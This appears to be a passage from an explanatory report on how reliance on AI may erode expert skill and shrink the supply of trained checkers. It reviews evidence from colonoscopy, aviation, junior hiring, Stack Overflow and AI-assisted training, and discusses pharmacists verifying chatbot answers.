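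Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish drop could come from a habit that fades. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, which suggests they never relied on it much. The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest decline, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

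People in aviation and nuclear power have worried for longer about skills fading without practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they landed by hand. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active, and those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they return. A similar rule could require pharmacists to check some answers each month without software and take a regular test with planted errors. Someone would have to record how often they did the unaided checks. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but three years later its auditor found that it was poorly placed to tell how often they did.

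### Fewer beginners

Practice keeps existing experts sharp but doesn't replace them when they retire. The clearest warning of a shortage comes from software, where today's junior developers would be checking technical answers in ten years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports substantial falls in employment among early-career developers.

The pattern extends beyond software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Employers mostly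 hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know how much of this AI caused. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

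Other researchers disagree about the cause:

- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that junior and senior job postings in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT.
- A study by Lambert and Schindler, which the Stanford lab summarizes, found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.
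- In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues found a 5.5 percent relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs by early 2025, but blamed higher interest rates for the wider fall in job postings.
- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch.

American entry-level job postings fell 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose 14.7 percent, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). AI probably explains part of this gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The cause matters for the future supply of checkers. If high interest rates are reducing junior hiring, it may recover when rates fall, but employers have little reason to hire juniors again if AI does their work.

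*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when tasks were more complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They still expected AI to reduce their hiring of both juniors and experienced staff over the next two years.

These figures are weak evidence about pharmacists or doctors, who must complete supervised training to get a licence. Licensing protects the number of training places better than an ordinary job market does, but it doesn't ensure that trainees think about a case before they look at the AI's answer.

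### When the questions stop coming

Experts have also trained one another in public, for free. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, beginners could read the corrections under a bad answer and later write answers themselves. Users posted around 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, but fewer than 5,000 a month by the end of 2025.

Stack Overflow was losing activity years before ChatGPT, and many beginners complained of a hostile welcome. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT reduced posting there by about a quarter within six months, based on a comparison with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Good posts declined as well as poor ones. Burtch and colleagues found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that social ties there keep people involved.

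Researchers know less about why volunteers stop answering questions. Many enjoy helping, learning and building a reputation, all of which depend on people asking questions. Some also object to how companies treat their work. Stack Overflow moderators went on strike in 2023 over limits on removing suspected AI-written answers, and in 2024 some users tried to delete their answers after the company made a deal with OpenAI. The lack of questions probably accounts for more of the lost answers than these protests do.

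### Faster training and fewer errors

AI could also train experts faster than routine work does. A pharmacy student might practice on 200 simulated patients in a month, including 20 with poor kidney function, while she would see only a few such patients at a real pharmacy. Catalini and colleagues expect such simulated practice to help people master their work sooner. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, though they caution that exercises may not cover the full range of real cases.

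Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. Across the trials it reviews, people who asked for explanations or hints tended to keep what they had learned, while those who asked for finished answers did worse. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations or hints may already have been better learners.

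The evidence from colonoscopy training is encouraging but limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. With three doctors in each group, one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomized trials in which AI helped trainees while they used it, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

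Employers therefore need to test people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in skill. The results suggest that supervised contests that ban AI screen out people who had it do their practice for them, while still admitting those who used it to help them practice.

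Chatbots can also free experts' time. If 100,000 pharmacists each spent one hour a day checking answers instead of handling routine questions, they could check 600,000 answers a day, about 30 percent of the 2 million that the earlier screen would flag among 40 million. Trainees learn from those routine questions, so it would make sense to have them answer some before seeing the chatbot's reply.

Better chatbots may reduce the need for checking faster than experts lose skill. Suppose the number of wrong answers that reach a team of pharmacists falls from 200 to 50 a day over five years, while the share they catch falls from 60 to 50 percent. They would then miss 25 wrong answers a day instead of 80. But if a bad update brought the number back up to 200 a day, they would miss 100. Protecting against such a failure may not cost much. In Gan and Gan's simulation, keeping enough skill to catch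 half of all errors whenever the software fails adds about 15 percent to costs with the strongest software, and nothing with the two weaker versions.
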